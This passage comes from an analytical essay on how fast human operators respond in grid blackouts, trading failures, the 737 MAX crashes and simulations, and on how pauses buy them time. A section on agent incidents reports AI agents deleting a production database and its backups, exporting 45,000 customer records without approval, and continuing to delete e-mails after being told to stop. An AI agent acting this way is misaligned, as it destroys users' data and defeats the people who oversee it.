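A second, very different response occurred the same afternoon. The loss of the second line at 15:32 overloaded the third, which AEP partly owned. By 15:35, AEP had noticed the overload and asked PJM, its regional coordinator, to cut 350 megawatts of scheduled power transfers. They were still discussing the request when the line dropped out, 9.5 minutes after the overload began. Detection took about three minutes, but the full response time is censored, known only to exceed 9.5 minutes. Faster operators would hardly have helped, because such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes to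 take effect, and this one would barely have reduced the overload.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Operators in Spain were already busy when the grid began to collapse on 28 April 2025. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes how power flows had begun to oscillate. The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol that damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, which stayed within its permitted range.

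Operators in Spain lower high voltages by manually connecting shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power (the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage). They had disconnected some reactors when the voltage fell during the oscillations, and reconnecting reactors afterwards helped to steady the voltage until 12:32. About 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected at that point, but the voltage then rose too quickly for the operators to connect the rest.

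Generators began to disconnect because of the high voltage. The first 355 megawatts dropped out at 12:32:57, followed by 727 megawatts at 12:33:16 and 928 megawatts a second later. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost all its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. Automatic load shedding operated but could not stop the collapse, because lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltages.

The separation came 24 seconds after the first of these trips. Digital Substation's figure of about 90 seconds must be counted from an earlier point, because the whole peninsula was without power before 12:34. If the clock starts at 12:32:00, when manual switching stopped keeping pace, the operators' response time is censored at 81 seconds.

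This adds almost nothing to an estimate of response time. With a σ of 0.6, more than 99.9 per cent of responses would take longer than 81 seconds if the median for connecting another reactor were 10 minutes, and 91 per cent would if it were three minutes, so the collapse is compatible with either median. The reactors that operators connected earlier that day are much more useful, because a log of when the voltage required each one and when it came into service would show how long completed responses took.

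It is also uncertain whether faster switching would have prevented the blackout. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argues that its reactors worked correctly but could not replace the continuous voltage control that certain power plants were required to provide. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but ENTSO-E also found that conventional plants' voltage support was ineffective and that renewable plants did not adjust their reactive power to the voltage. The margin for error was also small. Spain's upper voltage limit was 435 kilovolts, and Meyer-Tien notes in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440.

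According to pv magazine, operators also could not monitor in real time how far generators' reactive power fell short of what the grid required. An analyst who treats that shortfall as the first detectable sign would be measuring the operators' response time from something they could not see.

### Knight Capital in 2012

A technician at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, had installed new order-routing software on only seven of eight servers. On 1 August 2012, customers' orders activated obsolete code on the eighth. The code kept buying and selling shares after it had filled the orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million and settled the case without admitting or denying the commission's findings.

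The response time is about 45 minutes if measured from the market's opening at 9:30. An internal system sent 97 e-mails about the error before then, and measuring from the first, at 8:01, gives about 134 minutes. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them, so measuring from the opening is fairer to the people involved, though the first e-mail is a more useful starting point for estimating how much time a proper alert could have saved.

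Detection was fast, because senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. Diagnosis took much longer, because the account collected trades from several sources and staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and did not show the limits that the account had exceeded.

While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the obsolete code on those servers too and made the problem worse. A timeline that records only the final, successful action would omit this removal. A simulation should include it among the harmful actions described earlier, with its own time and effect on the damage.

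Knight's staff could have stopped the losses by disconnecting the system from the market, without first finding the cause. The SEC faulted the firm for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect. Much of the 45 minutes may be due to that lack of guidance, so it is a poor estimate of how long it typically takes to diagnose a software fault.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Before the 737 MAX entered service, Boeing assumed that pilots would act immediately if its MCAS software pushed the nose down by mistake. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, compares this assumption with three flights in which a faulty sensor activated MCAS. Pilots could counter each movement with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS could act again five seconds later. They had to use two cutout switches to stop it.

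| Flight | First automatic movement | First response | Cutout switches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | 10 seconds | Crew countered it | Used after several movements | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | 10 seconds | Crew countered it | No use described | Crashed, 189 dead |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | 9 seconds | Captain partly countered it, starting about 3 seconds after it ended | Used after the second movement, later apparently switched back | Crashed, 157 dead |

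On the Ethiopian flight, the captain's first response came about 12 seconds after the automatic movement began. Boeing's assumption also covered recognising the fault and following the correct procedure, which includes the cutout switches, so timing only this first action could make the assumption look roughly right. The Lion Air 610 crew extended the flaps, which kept MCAS from operating for almost two minutes, and then countered more than 20 further movements in six minutes. They had not used the cutout switches when the flight ended, so their response time for that action is censored at roughly eight minutes.

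Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the tests reproduced only the unwanted movement. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. Its account of the flights relies on preliminary accident reports and does not give a time for every action.

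The crew of the previous Lion Air flight also failed to respond as Boeing had assumed, but landed safely. Their response probably became widely known only because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight.

### Failures between people and AI agents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies 695 incidents involving AI agents, programs that act towards a user's goals. It assigns each incident to one or more of 12 kinds of failure. One kind, "no timely intervention", covers failures that people could see but had no meaningful chance to stop before they took effect.

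In all 60 incidents in this category, users were, by definition, too late. In 54 of them, the agent was highly autonomous, meaning that it took the lead and people only delegated the task, approved proposals or watched. In the other six, a person was involved at each step, but the output took effect as soon as the system produced it.

The category makes up 22 per cent of the 242 high-autonomy incidents and about 1 per cent of the 453 others. The researchers do not infer from such differences how common these failures are in use, and their search method supports this caution. They searched 3,754 records in two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, by product name, tag and title. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates, of which 255 did not meet the criteria. They also checked 280 of the records that their searches had not selected, and 23 were relevant.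 At that rate, the searches missed about 230 incidents. The databases also contain only incidents that became public.

The coding seems fairly reliable, since two researchers independently coded 139 incidents and agreed closely on autonomy and reasonably well on the kinds of failure. But the category combines different problems. In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, an agent exported 45,000 customer records because no step required approval. Speed was the problem in the first case, but in the second a person might have had plenty of time to respond if the agent had been required to ask.

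A simulation can use the nine seconds as the time available to intervene, but not as an estimate of how long the company's staff would have needed to notice the deletion and stop it. The databases do not record how many actions an agent took after the last human input or whether the design included a checkpoint, so they cannot provide a distribution of response times.

A related category covers 42 incidents in which attempts to intervene failed. In one, a user saw an agent deleting e-mails and used a phone to tell it repeatedly to stop, without effect. By the time the user reached a computer and ended the program, the agent had deleted more than 200 e-mails. The user was quick to detect the problem and decide to intervene, so the delay was in execution.

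### Biases in the record

Investigators write long reports mainly about disasters, and this selection can distort an estimate more than censoring does. In the earlier worked example, operators miss a 15-minute deadline in a quarter of cases. If investigators report only those cases and record when the operators eventually acted, the median reported delay is 20 minutes, twice the true median of 10.

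This bias makes operators look slower than they are, while leaving out unfinished responses makes them look faster. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. An analyst can correct for the selection by dividing each late response's density, *f*(*t*), by *S*(*A*), the probability of missing the deadline *A*. To do this, the analyst must know the deadline and be sure that every missed deadline, and nothing else, produced a report.

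Hindsight affects which moment analysts choose as the start of a delay. Once investigators know the cause, an ignored e-mail or a puzzling telephone call looks like an obvious warning, but they rarely count the similar messages that meant nothing on other days. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the expert panel published a factual report in October 2025, before it turned to root causes. This order offers some protection against hindsight. Analysts can go further by choosing the first detectable sign from a timeline that stops before the collapse.

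The small number of incidents is harder to overcome. The response times in this section range from 12 seconds for a pilot's first correction to more than an hour for grid operators without alarms. The tasks have so little in common that averaging these times would be meaningless, and an analyst may have only one or two cases of any single task.

### Adding near misses and simulator data

Near misses provide the successful responses that disaster reports leave out, but to use them correctly the analyst must know how often people report them. In the 15-minute example, 1,000 disturbances would lead to about 250 disasters and 750 rescues. If investigators record every disaster but only one rescue in ten, the record contains 250 disasters and 75 rescues, and operators appear to be late 77 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent. Counting each rescue ten times corrects this. But if people mainly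 report the narrowest escapes, the recorded rescues will still be slower than rescues in general.

Near misses can also reveal weaknesses that could later cause a disaster. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its systems mistakenly used test data to generate price quotes. According to the SEC, the firm fixed that problem but did not consider more broadly whether its controls could stop erroneous orders.

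Simulators remove several biases. The experimenter knows when the first sign appeared and can time every crew, including those that succeed. The run can also continue after the deadline, as it did in the Halden experiments, so slow crews' times need not be censored. But the data can mislead if the scenario is unrealistic, as Boeing's tests without the additional alerts showed. The choice of participants also matters, and HeraldNet reports a suggestion that tests for the 737 MAX include regular airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots.

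Simulator participants expect trouble, so their times are more useful for estimating how much response times vary than for estimating how long detection takes. In the example with three completed responses and two collapses, the exponential fit puts the median between about 5 and 58 minutes. A lognormal fit with σ fixed at 0.57, the value EPRI measured for nuclear crews responding to alarms, gives a median of about 13 minutes and a range of 7 to 23. This narrower range is valid only if response times in the incidents vary about as much as those crews' did.

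## How far simulated damage depends on the assumed response time

Incident data can leave the median response time uncertain by a factor of three or more. Whether that uncertainty matters depends on the system, and a modeller can test this by running the same simulation with several response times and comparing the damage.

### Fifteen minutes, thirty minutes and five hours

Schläpfer and colleagues ran such a comparison on a standard test grid with 73 nodes, 120 lines and 96 generating units. The grid has three control areas, each with its own operator. If a line between two areas overloads, the two operators first spend the two minutes described earlier contacting each other. The operator responsible for the line then needs more time to find a solution, and the researchers varied this delay. If the line is within one area, its operator does not need the contact step. After the delay, the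 program calculates a correction that brings every line in the areas concerned to at most 80 per cent of its rating. It adjusts power plants near the overload first and sheds load only as a last resort.

The researchers raised peak demand and generating capacity to 1.37 times their standard values, the highest level at which no line overloads unless some component fails first. Without operators, the simulated grid then had frequent large blackouts, most with 10,000 to 100,000 megawatt-hours of unserved energy.

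System splitting, in which line failures break the grid into islands, was the main cause of these blackouts. Raising the operators' response time from 15 to 30 minutes increased the unserved energy from splitting by about 26 per cent. Operators who acted after five hours still cut this unserved energy by about 30 per cent. Slower responses also increased the losses from generation shortages, because islands cannot share reserves. The operators themselves shed a negligible amount of load.

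The two percentages have different baselines. If splitting causes 100 units of unserved energy without operators, operators who act after five hours reduce that to about 70. Acting after 30 minutes presumably leaves no more than that, so acting after 15 minutes leaves at most about 56.

Schläpfer and colleagues compared a 15-minute response with no response on their model of the Swiss high-voltage grid, which has 229 lines and a single operator. The operator prevented a large share of the blackouts above 200 megawatts but made less difference to small ones. A large blackout usually requires many lines to fail in turn, which gives the operator more chances to intervene. The researchers did not test other delays on this grid, so an operator who took 30 minutes might have done almost as well.

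### Why a five-hour delay still helped

The five-hour result depends on the model's trip rule, the random threshold between 100 and 140 per cent described earlier. At 110 per cent of its rating, a line has a one-in-four chance of tripping at once. If it does not trip, it can carry the overload for hours, until demand rises or another component fails. An operator who arrives after five hours may therefore find the line still in service.

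Heating would remove most of these opportunities. With the 15-minute time constant from the earlier worked example, a line lasts 15 minutes at 110 per cent load and only 44 minutes at 101 per cent. Even with a time constant of three hours, a line would last five hours only if its overload were no more than about 4 per cent. In a model with heating, a five-hour response would probably be little better than no response.

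Leaving out heating may also understate how much the damage grows when operators take 30 minutes to respond instead of 15. With the 15-minute time constant, operators who act after 15 minutes save lines overloaded by up to 10 per cent, but after 30 minutes they save only lines overloaded by up to about 3 per cent.

The 26 per cent figure may also depend on the demand data, which are hourly. The model adds a new random deviation every hour. If demand changes only on the hour and an overload starts at a random minute, the next change comes within 15 minutes in a quarter of cases and within 30 minutes in half. More frequent changes in demand could give a different result.

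### Why risk can rise fastest at short delays

Yao and colleagues represent redispatch as a queue of commands in their tree-search model. Each overload adds a command, which starts after a fixed delay. The power plants then change their output gradually, at a limited rate. If a newer command is due to start before they finish, it replaces the one in progress. Suppose the delay is 10 minutes, the plants need another eight minutes to change their output, and a second overload occurs four minutes after the first. The first command starts at minute 10, and the second replaces it at minute 14, before the plants have finished.

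The tenth overload gets a response after the same delay as the first, because these commands do not slow one another down the way alarms in a flood do.

Yao and colleagues varied the response delay on a grid with only four nodes and five lines, one of which had already failed. The expected loss of load rose with the delay, most steeply when the delay was short. Since operators usually start a redispatch within 5 to 10 minutes, they conclude that making operators faster could reduce risk effectively.

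The steep start may arise because lines in the model fail at constant average rates within each interval. The risk of a failure during the delay therefore follows the exponential curve described earlier, which is steepest at zero. With one failure every 30 minutes on average, the first five minutes of delay add 15 percentage points to the risk, but going from 30 to 35 minutes adds only 6. If a line instead overheats after exactly 15 minutes, a delay of 5 or 10 minutes does no harm.

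The curve may also flatten at long delays because the runs were short. In another test on this grid, each run covered 60 minutes. If the delay experiment had the same limit, any delay longer than 60 minutes had the same effect as no action.

Yao and colleagues also simulated the 73-node test grid, but only with a 30-minute delay. The program found 90 per cent of the final risk in about nine minutes, so running it to that point for ten different delays would have taken roughly an hour and a half.

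### Faults that do not spread

Delay has a simpler effect in local distribution grids. In *The Impact of Operators' Performance in the Reliability of Cyber-Physical Power Distribution*, Bessani, Fanucchi and colleagues (2016) simulated a network of 13 branches fed by three supply lines. After a fault, the operators isolate the damaged branch and switch the healthy ones to another supply. Customers on the affected branches have no power while the operators decide what to do.

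As the simulated mean response time increased from 0 to 60 minutes, the average customer's time without power rose 19 per cent, from 0.95 to 1.14 hours a year. The increase was almost exactly linear, with each additional minute of response time adding about 11 seconds a year. The published percentages don't show this because two of them are wrong. The paper lists increases of 1.3 per cent for 5 minutes and 1.6 per cent for 10, but its figures in hours work out to 1.6 and 3.2 per cent.

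The whole network had about 1.9 failures a year, or one every 4,600 hours, so a second failure almost never happened while the operators were deciding. Their delay prolonged outages but didn't cause new ones. Bessani and colleagues expect a chain effect in larger systems, where another failure may come before the operators have dealt with the first. In their small network, slow operators mattered far less than communication failures, which more than doubled the time without power, from 0.46 to 0.95 hours, when added to the simulation.

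### Where delay matters most

At the other extreme, the damage is complete before anyone acts. In *Efficient Response to Cascading Disaster Spreading*, Buzna, Peters and colleagues simulated networks of 500 nodes in which a damaged node disturbs its neighbours and emergency resources arrive after a delay. When the resources went to damaged nodes, the amount needed for a full recovery rose with the delay up to a critical point. Further delay made little difference because the damage had already reached the entire network.

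In some networks, a longer delay even reduced the resources needed. Resources in the model stay wherever they are first sent, so an early response can put too many in the first nodes to fail and leave too few for the rest.

Delay should therefore matter most when failures develop about as fast as people respond. As a test, the next table shows the effect of doubling the response time in two simple models. In the first, operators must respond to an overheating line by a fixed deadline, and their response times are lognormal with a σ of 0.6. In the second, failures occur at a constant average rate and operators respond after a fixed delay. The last two columns give the increase in the chance that operators respond too late.

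| Time to next failure ÷ original response time | Overheating line (percentage points) | Random failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 9 |
| 4 | 11 | 17 |
| 2 | 38 | 24 |
| 1 | 38 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

For the overheating line, the first column uses the deadline and the median response time. For random failures, it uses the average time to the next failure.

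The pattern holds in both models, but it is much broader for random failures. With random failures, each extra minute of delay does the most harm when the delay is near zero, as on the four-node grid, but each doubling does the most harm when the delay is close to the typical time between failures. These two findings seem to conflict, but the pattern is consistent with both.

The pattern describes absolute changes in risk. In the top row, the chance of missing the overheating line's deadline rises only from 0.006 to 0.4 per cent, but that is about a sixtyfold increase. The response time still matters a great deal if missing the deadline would black out a whole country.

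A single cascade can also fit different rows of the table at different times. In a simulation of the Polish grid by Song and colleagues, lines failed slowly at first and then faster as the failures accumulated. The operators' speed may decide the outcome early in such a run but make no difference later.

Real outage records give a rough idea of how often operators' speed could matter. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) counts a new cascade whenever at least an hour passes between outages, because operators have usually finished acting by then. This rule groups 10,942 automatic line outages into 6,687 cascades, so 39 per cent of the outages came less than an hour after the previous one. If operators finish within an hour, acting faster could have prevented at most this share. The true share must be smaller, because some of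 these outages came within seconds of the previous one and others followed by coincidence.

When failures spread about as fast as people respond, the average damage can be misleading. Buzna and colleagues found that at intermediate delays, the response either stopped the damage quickly or failed to keep it from spreading through the whole network. The average describes neither outcome, so a modeller should report the full distribution.

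### Average, spread and quality of the response

A response can be slow on average, unpredictable or ineffective, and a study that varies only the average delay cannot separate the effects of these problems. Schläpfer and colleagues gave each operator a fixed delay. Bessani and colleagues drew response times from a normal distribution whose standard deviation was always a fifth of the mean, so the spread rose with the average. The larger spread hardly affected their result, because the average time without power depends only on the average delay when each minute of delay adds the same amount to the time without power.

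The spread of response times matters when there is a deadline, but the earlier comparison of two values of σ kept the median constant, so the mean changed too. If the mean stays at 12 minutes while σ rises from 0.28 to 0.6, the chance of missing a 22.6-minute deadline rises from 1 to 9 per cent, and the chance of missing a 9-minute deadline falls from 81 to 57 per cent. To isolate the effect of spread, a modeller has to vary it at a constant mean and try more than one deadline.

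The operators in all three power-grid studies always choose the best available action, which probably exaggerates the value of speed. In the earlier worked example, halving the median response time cut the chance of being late at 120 per cent load by 40 percentage points. The line's chance of failing falls by the same amount if timely actions always work, but by only 28 points if they work 70 per cent of the time. If hurrying made operators so careless that fewer than 36 per cent of their timely actions worked, the faster operators would save fewer lines than the slower ones.

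The quality of the response also matters less when the response is late. Buzna and colleagues found that their best and worst strategies for distributing resources differed greatly when the response was early and resources were plentiful, but only slightly when delays were long or resources were few. Studies that test only the quality of the response may therefore produce different results if operators are slower. Kamyab and colleagues' study, which varies the probability of operator failure, is one example.

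### Varying several assumptions at once

The effect of response time depends on other inputs, so varying it alone can mislead. Schläpfer and colleagues tested four loading levels without operators, but varied the response time only at the highest. Their results do not show whether increasing the response time from 15 to 30 minutes would matter as much on a lightly loaded grid.

The trip rule is another such input. *A study of cascading failures in real and synthetic power grid topologies* (2016) describes a "latent period" in which a cascade is still localised and intervention may be able to stop it. The length of this period varies linearly with the lines' tolerance for overload. The study measures it in simulation steps, so a modeller who wanted to add operators would first have to decide how many minutes a step lasts. The size of the initial failure may matter as well, and *Dynamics of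 critical cascades in interdependent networks* (2025) examines how it affects a similar slow phase before collapse.

A modeller who fixes the time available to operators can misjudge how much their response time matters. Suppose operators respond in either 5 or 20 minutes. If the time available is fixed at 1 minute, both responses are late, and if it is fixed at 60, both are in time, so response time appears irrelevant. If it is fixed at 10 minutes, only the faster response is in time, so response time alone appears to decide the outcome.

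Variance-based sensitivity analysis avoids this by varying all the inputs together. It measures how much of the variance in the output *Y* comes from each input *X*ᵢ. The first-order Sobol index is

*S*ᵢ = V[E(*Y* | *X*ᵢ)] / V(*Y*),

where E(*Y* | *X*ᵢ) is the average output for a given value of *X*ᵢ and V is the variance. If the inputs are independent, this is the share of the variance that would disappear on average if the modeller knew *X*ᵢ. The total index adds the effects that *X*ᵢ has in combination with other inputs:

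*S*ₜᵢ = 1 − V[E(*Y* | all inputs except *X*ᵢ)] / V(*Y*).

In the example with six combinations, let *Y* be 1 if the operators are late and 0 otherwise. The response time then has a first-order index of 0.11 and a total index of 0.33, so two thirds of its influence depends on the time available. The time available has a first-order index of 0.67 and a total index of 0.89. These values depend on the assumed ranges. If response times varied only between 5 and 8 minutes, both indices for response time would be zero.

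Rocchetta, Patelli and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of load-generation variability on power grid cascading failures*, applied this method to a cascade model. They varied demand at 17 nodes of a test grid, but not operators' response time, and measured the 95th percentile of the demand not served. Demand at two nodes had the most influence, with first-order indices of 0.39 and 0.29 and total indices of 0.44 and 0.40. Low demand at these nodes made severe losses more likely, because power from cheap plants nearby then had to travel along heavily loaded lines to other parts of the grid.

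Sensitivity analysis can need a lot of computing. Rocchetta and colleagues simulated 2,444 initial failures for each of 50,000 demand patterns, or about 122 million cascades. They also used a screening method that needs less computing. It changes one input at a time from 250 random starting points and shows whether each input raises or lowers the damage. *Multi-Scenario and Stochastic Thermo-Electro-Mechanical Modeling of Failure in Power Transmission Lines* (2024) uses a polynomial approximation to calculate Sobol indices for a physical model of line failure, which takes far fewer runs than Monte Carlo sampling.

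Many researchers still vary one input at a time. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. Of these, 41 per cent used a global method, which varies inputs together, and 34 per cent changed one input at a time. The rest had no sensitivity analysis or did not make the method clear. In energy research, the two approaches were about equally common. Ordinary practice is probably worse than these figures suggest, since the review covered only prominent papers that mentioned sensitivity analysis in their title, abstract or keywords.

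Studies of operator delay have done less to compare its effect with those of other inputs. Schläpfer and colleagues changed only the delay, as did Yao and colleagues, and Bessani and colleagues changed only the response-time distribution. Buzna and colleagues varied delay together with resources, strategy and network type, but did not calculate how much of the variation each one explained.

### The delay that reverses a conclusion

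To help a grid company choose between courses of action, a modeller can report the response time at which the better choice changes, because Sobol indices do not identify the better choice.

In the four-line example from Anghel and colleagues, the grid lost 73 megawatts if operators instantly combined load shedding with redispatch, 108 with load shedding alone and 974 with no action. Suppose that load shedding alone always takes effect in time, but the combination achieves nothing if it takes longer than 15 minutes. The combination then has the lower expected loss only if it is late less than 3.9 per cent of the time. With a σ of 0.6, this requires a median response time below 5.2 minutes. At a median of 10 minutes, the combination's expected loss is 298 megawatts, nearly three times the loss from load shedding alone.

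The switching point also depends on how much response times vary. Reducing σ to 0.28 raises it from 5.2 to 9.2 minutes. For an operator with a median response time of 7 minutes, the combination is therefore better if response times are consistent, and load shedding alone is better if they vary widely.

A time limit on the simulation can hide such a reversal. *Failure Probability Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* compares ways of running a grid over 1,000 simulations, each covering one hour with no operator action. One of these methods delays the first failure, and the paper concludes that this prevents later ones. However, a failure postponed beyond the hour is prevented only if operators act before it occurs. Repeating the simulations with limits of two or three hours would show how slow operators could be before the method lost its advantage.

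Buzna and colleagues come closest to reporting the response time at which a conclusion reverses. They identified the best strategy for each combination of six response delays and five amounts of resources. In networks with random links, sending resources to damaged nodes worked best when the response was quick, but protecting the nodes with the most outgoing links worked better when the response was slow and many nodes had already failed.

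## Simulating pauses and slower automation that give people time

Designers can give operators more time instead of making them faster. They can halt an automatic process, limit its speed, have a device stabilise the system until people are ready, or return control to a person.

Each measure changes a different part of a simulation. The table applies them to a case from the earlier worked example, in which operators have nine minutes to act. Their median response time is 10 minutes, with a σ of 0.6, so they are late 57 per cent of the time.

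| Measure | Change in the simulation | Example | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | The machines' clock stops while the operators' clock runs | 5-minute halt | 29% |
| Speed limit | Every step of the automatic process takes longer | Half speed | 16% |
| Automatic stabilising action | A device acts first and moves the deadline | Load on the line cut at once from 120 to 105% | 9% |
| Return of control | A takeover delay comes before the response, and later failures may become rarer | 2-minute takeover | 72% |

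A halt adds a fixed amount of time, while a speed limit multiplies the time operators already have. If they had one minute, a five-minute halt would let 20 per cent of them act in time, but halving the speed would let fewer than 1 per cent do so. A speed limit would have to slow the 3.9-second cascade described earlier about 150-fold to stretch it to ten minutes. Both measures suit markets and software better than power grids, because nobody can halt or slow a grid's physics.

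Returning control uses up time at first. It pays off only if the person then prevents enough later failures.

### The Flash Crash and its five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in what is now known as the Flash Crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) gives an edited summary of the official report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion in total. These contracts are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then quickly traded them with each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold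 faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same number had taken the company more than five hours.

By 2:45:27 pm, the price had fallen more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, and offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their morning level. A second later, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. According to CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, participants could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Trading resumed slightly above the low. In a separate submission, CME Group says the price then rose more than 40 points, about 4 per cent, in three minutes.

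A five-second pause is too short for a person to diagnose a market crash but long for a trading program. If programs that might buy need a median of half a second to reassess the price, with a σ of 0.6, practically all of them can respond within the pause. The original seller's program sold roughly 40,000 more contracts by 2:51 pm while the price was rising, so the pause probably helped by bringing back buyers. The evidence is limited to one event, with no comparable crash that went without a pause, and CME Group was describing its own safeguard.

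Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms' trading programs had paused automatically, and staff then had to check whether the price data were correct, how much risk the firm was carrying and whether exchanges might cancel trades. Some firms went back to manual trading but could follow only some of their usual securities, because volume had risen almost tenfold. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their level at 2:40 pm, some at a penny or less. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00 pm.

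These private pauses gave the firms' staff time, but they also removed buyers from a market that was still running. A simulation should therefore distinguish a market-wide halt from a pause by one participant, because many participants pausing at once can cause the shortage of buyers that a halt is meant to relieve.

### How long a pause people need

The next table gives the share of people who would finish their response within a pause. All three columns use a σ of 0.6. The medians of 5 and 10 minutes come from the worked example, and 26 minutes is roughly the median for nuclear crews in the complex tube-rupture scenario at Halden.

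| Length of pause | Median 5 minutes | Median 10 minutes | Median 26 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 50% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 15 minutes | 97% | 75% | 18% |
| 30 minutes | 99.9% | 97% | 59% |

After the Flash Crash, US regulators introduced a five-minute trading halt for any of the larger stocks whose price changed by 10 per cent within five minutes. According to the broker Stake, the whole US stock market halts for at least 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7 or 13 per cent from the previous day. With a median response time of 10 minutes, a five-minute halt is too short for most people, but a 15-minute halt is long enough for three quarters of people.

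The right length for a pause also depends on what caused the fall. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after a major news event. Programs can quickly replace missing orders, but people may need time to decide what the news means for a company's value.

### Halts and speed limits in a simulated market

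Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, tested a halt and a speed limit in the same agent-based model. In the model, 1,000 traders take turns to place an order for one share of a single stock, which has a true value of 10,000. Each order depends on the true value, the recent price trend and chance. After 30,000 turns, each order has a 15 per cent chance of becoming an immediate sale by mistake, and this continues for another 30,000 turns. As the price falls, other traders start selling in alarm and stop only when they have had time to work out that the true value has not changed.

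The halt is a circuit breaker, which stops all orders for a while when the price has moved by a set amount within a set number of turns. The speed limit is a price limit, which lets trading continue but rejects any price that differs by more than that amount from the price the same number of turns earlier. The table shows the average fall in price over 100 runs for four of the 35 settings.

| Permitted change | Within (turns) | Fall with price limit | Fall with circuit breaker |
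|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 298 | 152 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 302 | 207 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 313 | 266 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 315 | 315 |

With limits too loose to have any effect, the price fell by 2,054, so both measures prevented most of the fall.

All four settings let the price drop by 1 every 100 turns. Over the 30,000 turns with mistaken orders, that allows a drop of 300, and every result in the price-limit column is close to this figure. A speed limit therefore slows the damage, which continues until something else ends the trouble. If people have to end it, the price falls by roughly the permitted speed multiplied by their response time.

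With short windows, the circuit breaker did better than the price limit because of a side effect of the limit. Sell orders pile up at the lowest permitted price and expire only after 10,000 turns. If the limit moves down before these orders expire, they remain above it and block any recovery. One badly chosen price limit deepened the fall, to 2,194.

Part of the circuit breaker's success comes from the model's assumptions. The mistaken orders end at a fixed time and the alarmed traders calm down after a fixed period, even if trading is halted in the meantime. This amounts to assuming that people use the whole pause to find the error. Mizuta and Yagi limit their conclusion to mistaken orders in individual stocks. If a price falls because of bad news about the company, a halt may only postpone the fall.

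The simulated traders also cannot anticipate a halt. Real traders may rush to sell before the price reaches the threshold because they fear being unable to sell afterwards, and their selling can trigger the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. A modeller could include it by making simulated traders more likely to sell as the price approaches the threshold.

The model also has no second exchange that traders could move to. In 2010, the New York Stock Exchange had its own rule for slowing trade in volatile shares, while other exchanges kept trading as usual. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes the regulators' early hypothesis that this mismatch made the crash worse, although their final report did not treat it as a main cause.

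*Market stability vs. market resilience* (Jacob Leal and Napoletano, 2019) simulates a market with both slow and high-frequency traders. It tests circuit breakers, taxes, fees for cancelling orders and minimum resting times, which force traders to leave an order open for a set period. It finds a trade-off between keeping the market stable and letting it recover quickly. The Flash Crash suggests a reason for this trade-off. Fast programs sped up the fall, but they were also the only participants able to return to the market within five seconds.

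### Price jumps that end before anyone can respond

Some price movements end before a halt could help anyone. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) reports 18,520 sudden jumps in stock prices between 2006 and early 2011, or about 14 per trading day across the market. In each jump, a stock's price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8 per cent, all within 1.5 seconds.

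*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), an earlier version of the study, reports that the sizes of price jumps lasting more than a second followed a power law. The pattern broke down when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or sudden rises shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in checkmate, so the researchers concluded that only machines determine prices below this limit.

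In their model, the frequent jumps come from crowding. Traders choose among 2^(*m*+1) strategies, where *m* is the number of recent price movements they consider. Very fast programs have to be simple, so *m* is small and many of them use the same strategy at once. By the model's formulas, 1,000 traders who consider three movements share 16 strategies and produce typical price swings of at least 144 units. If they consider ten movements, they share 2,048 strategies and the swings shrink to about 23 units. The researchers therefore propose adding traders with different strategies, which could work at machine speed without depending on human response time.

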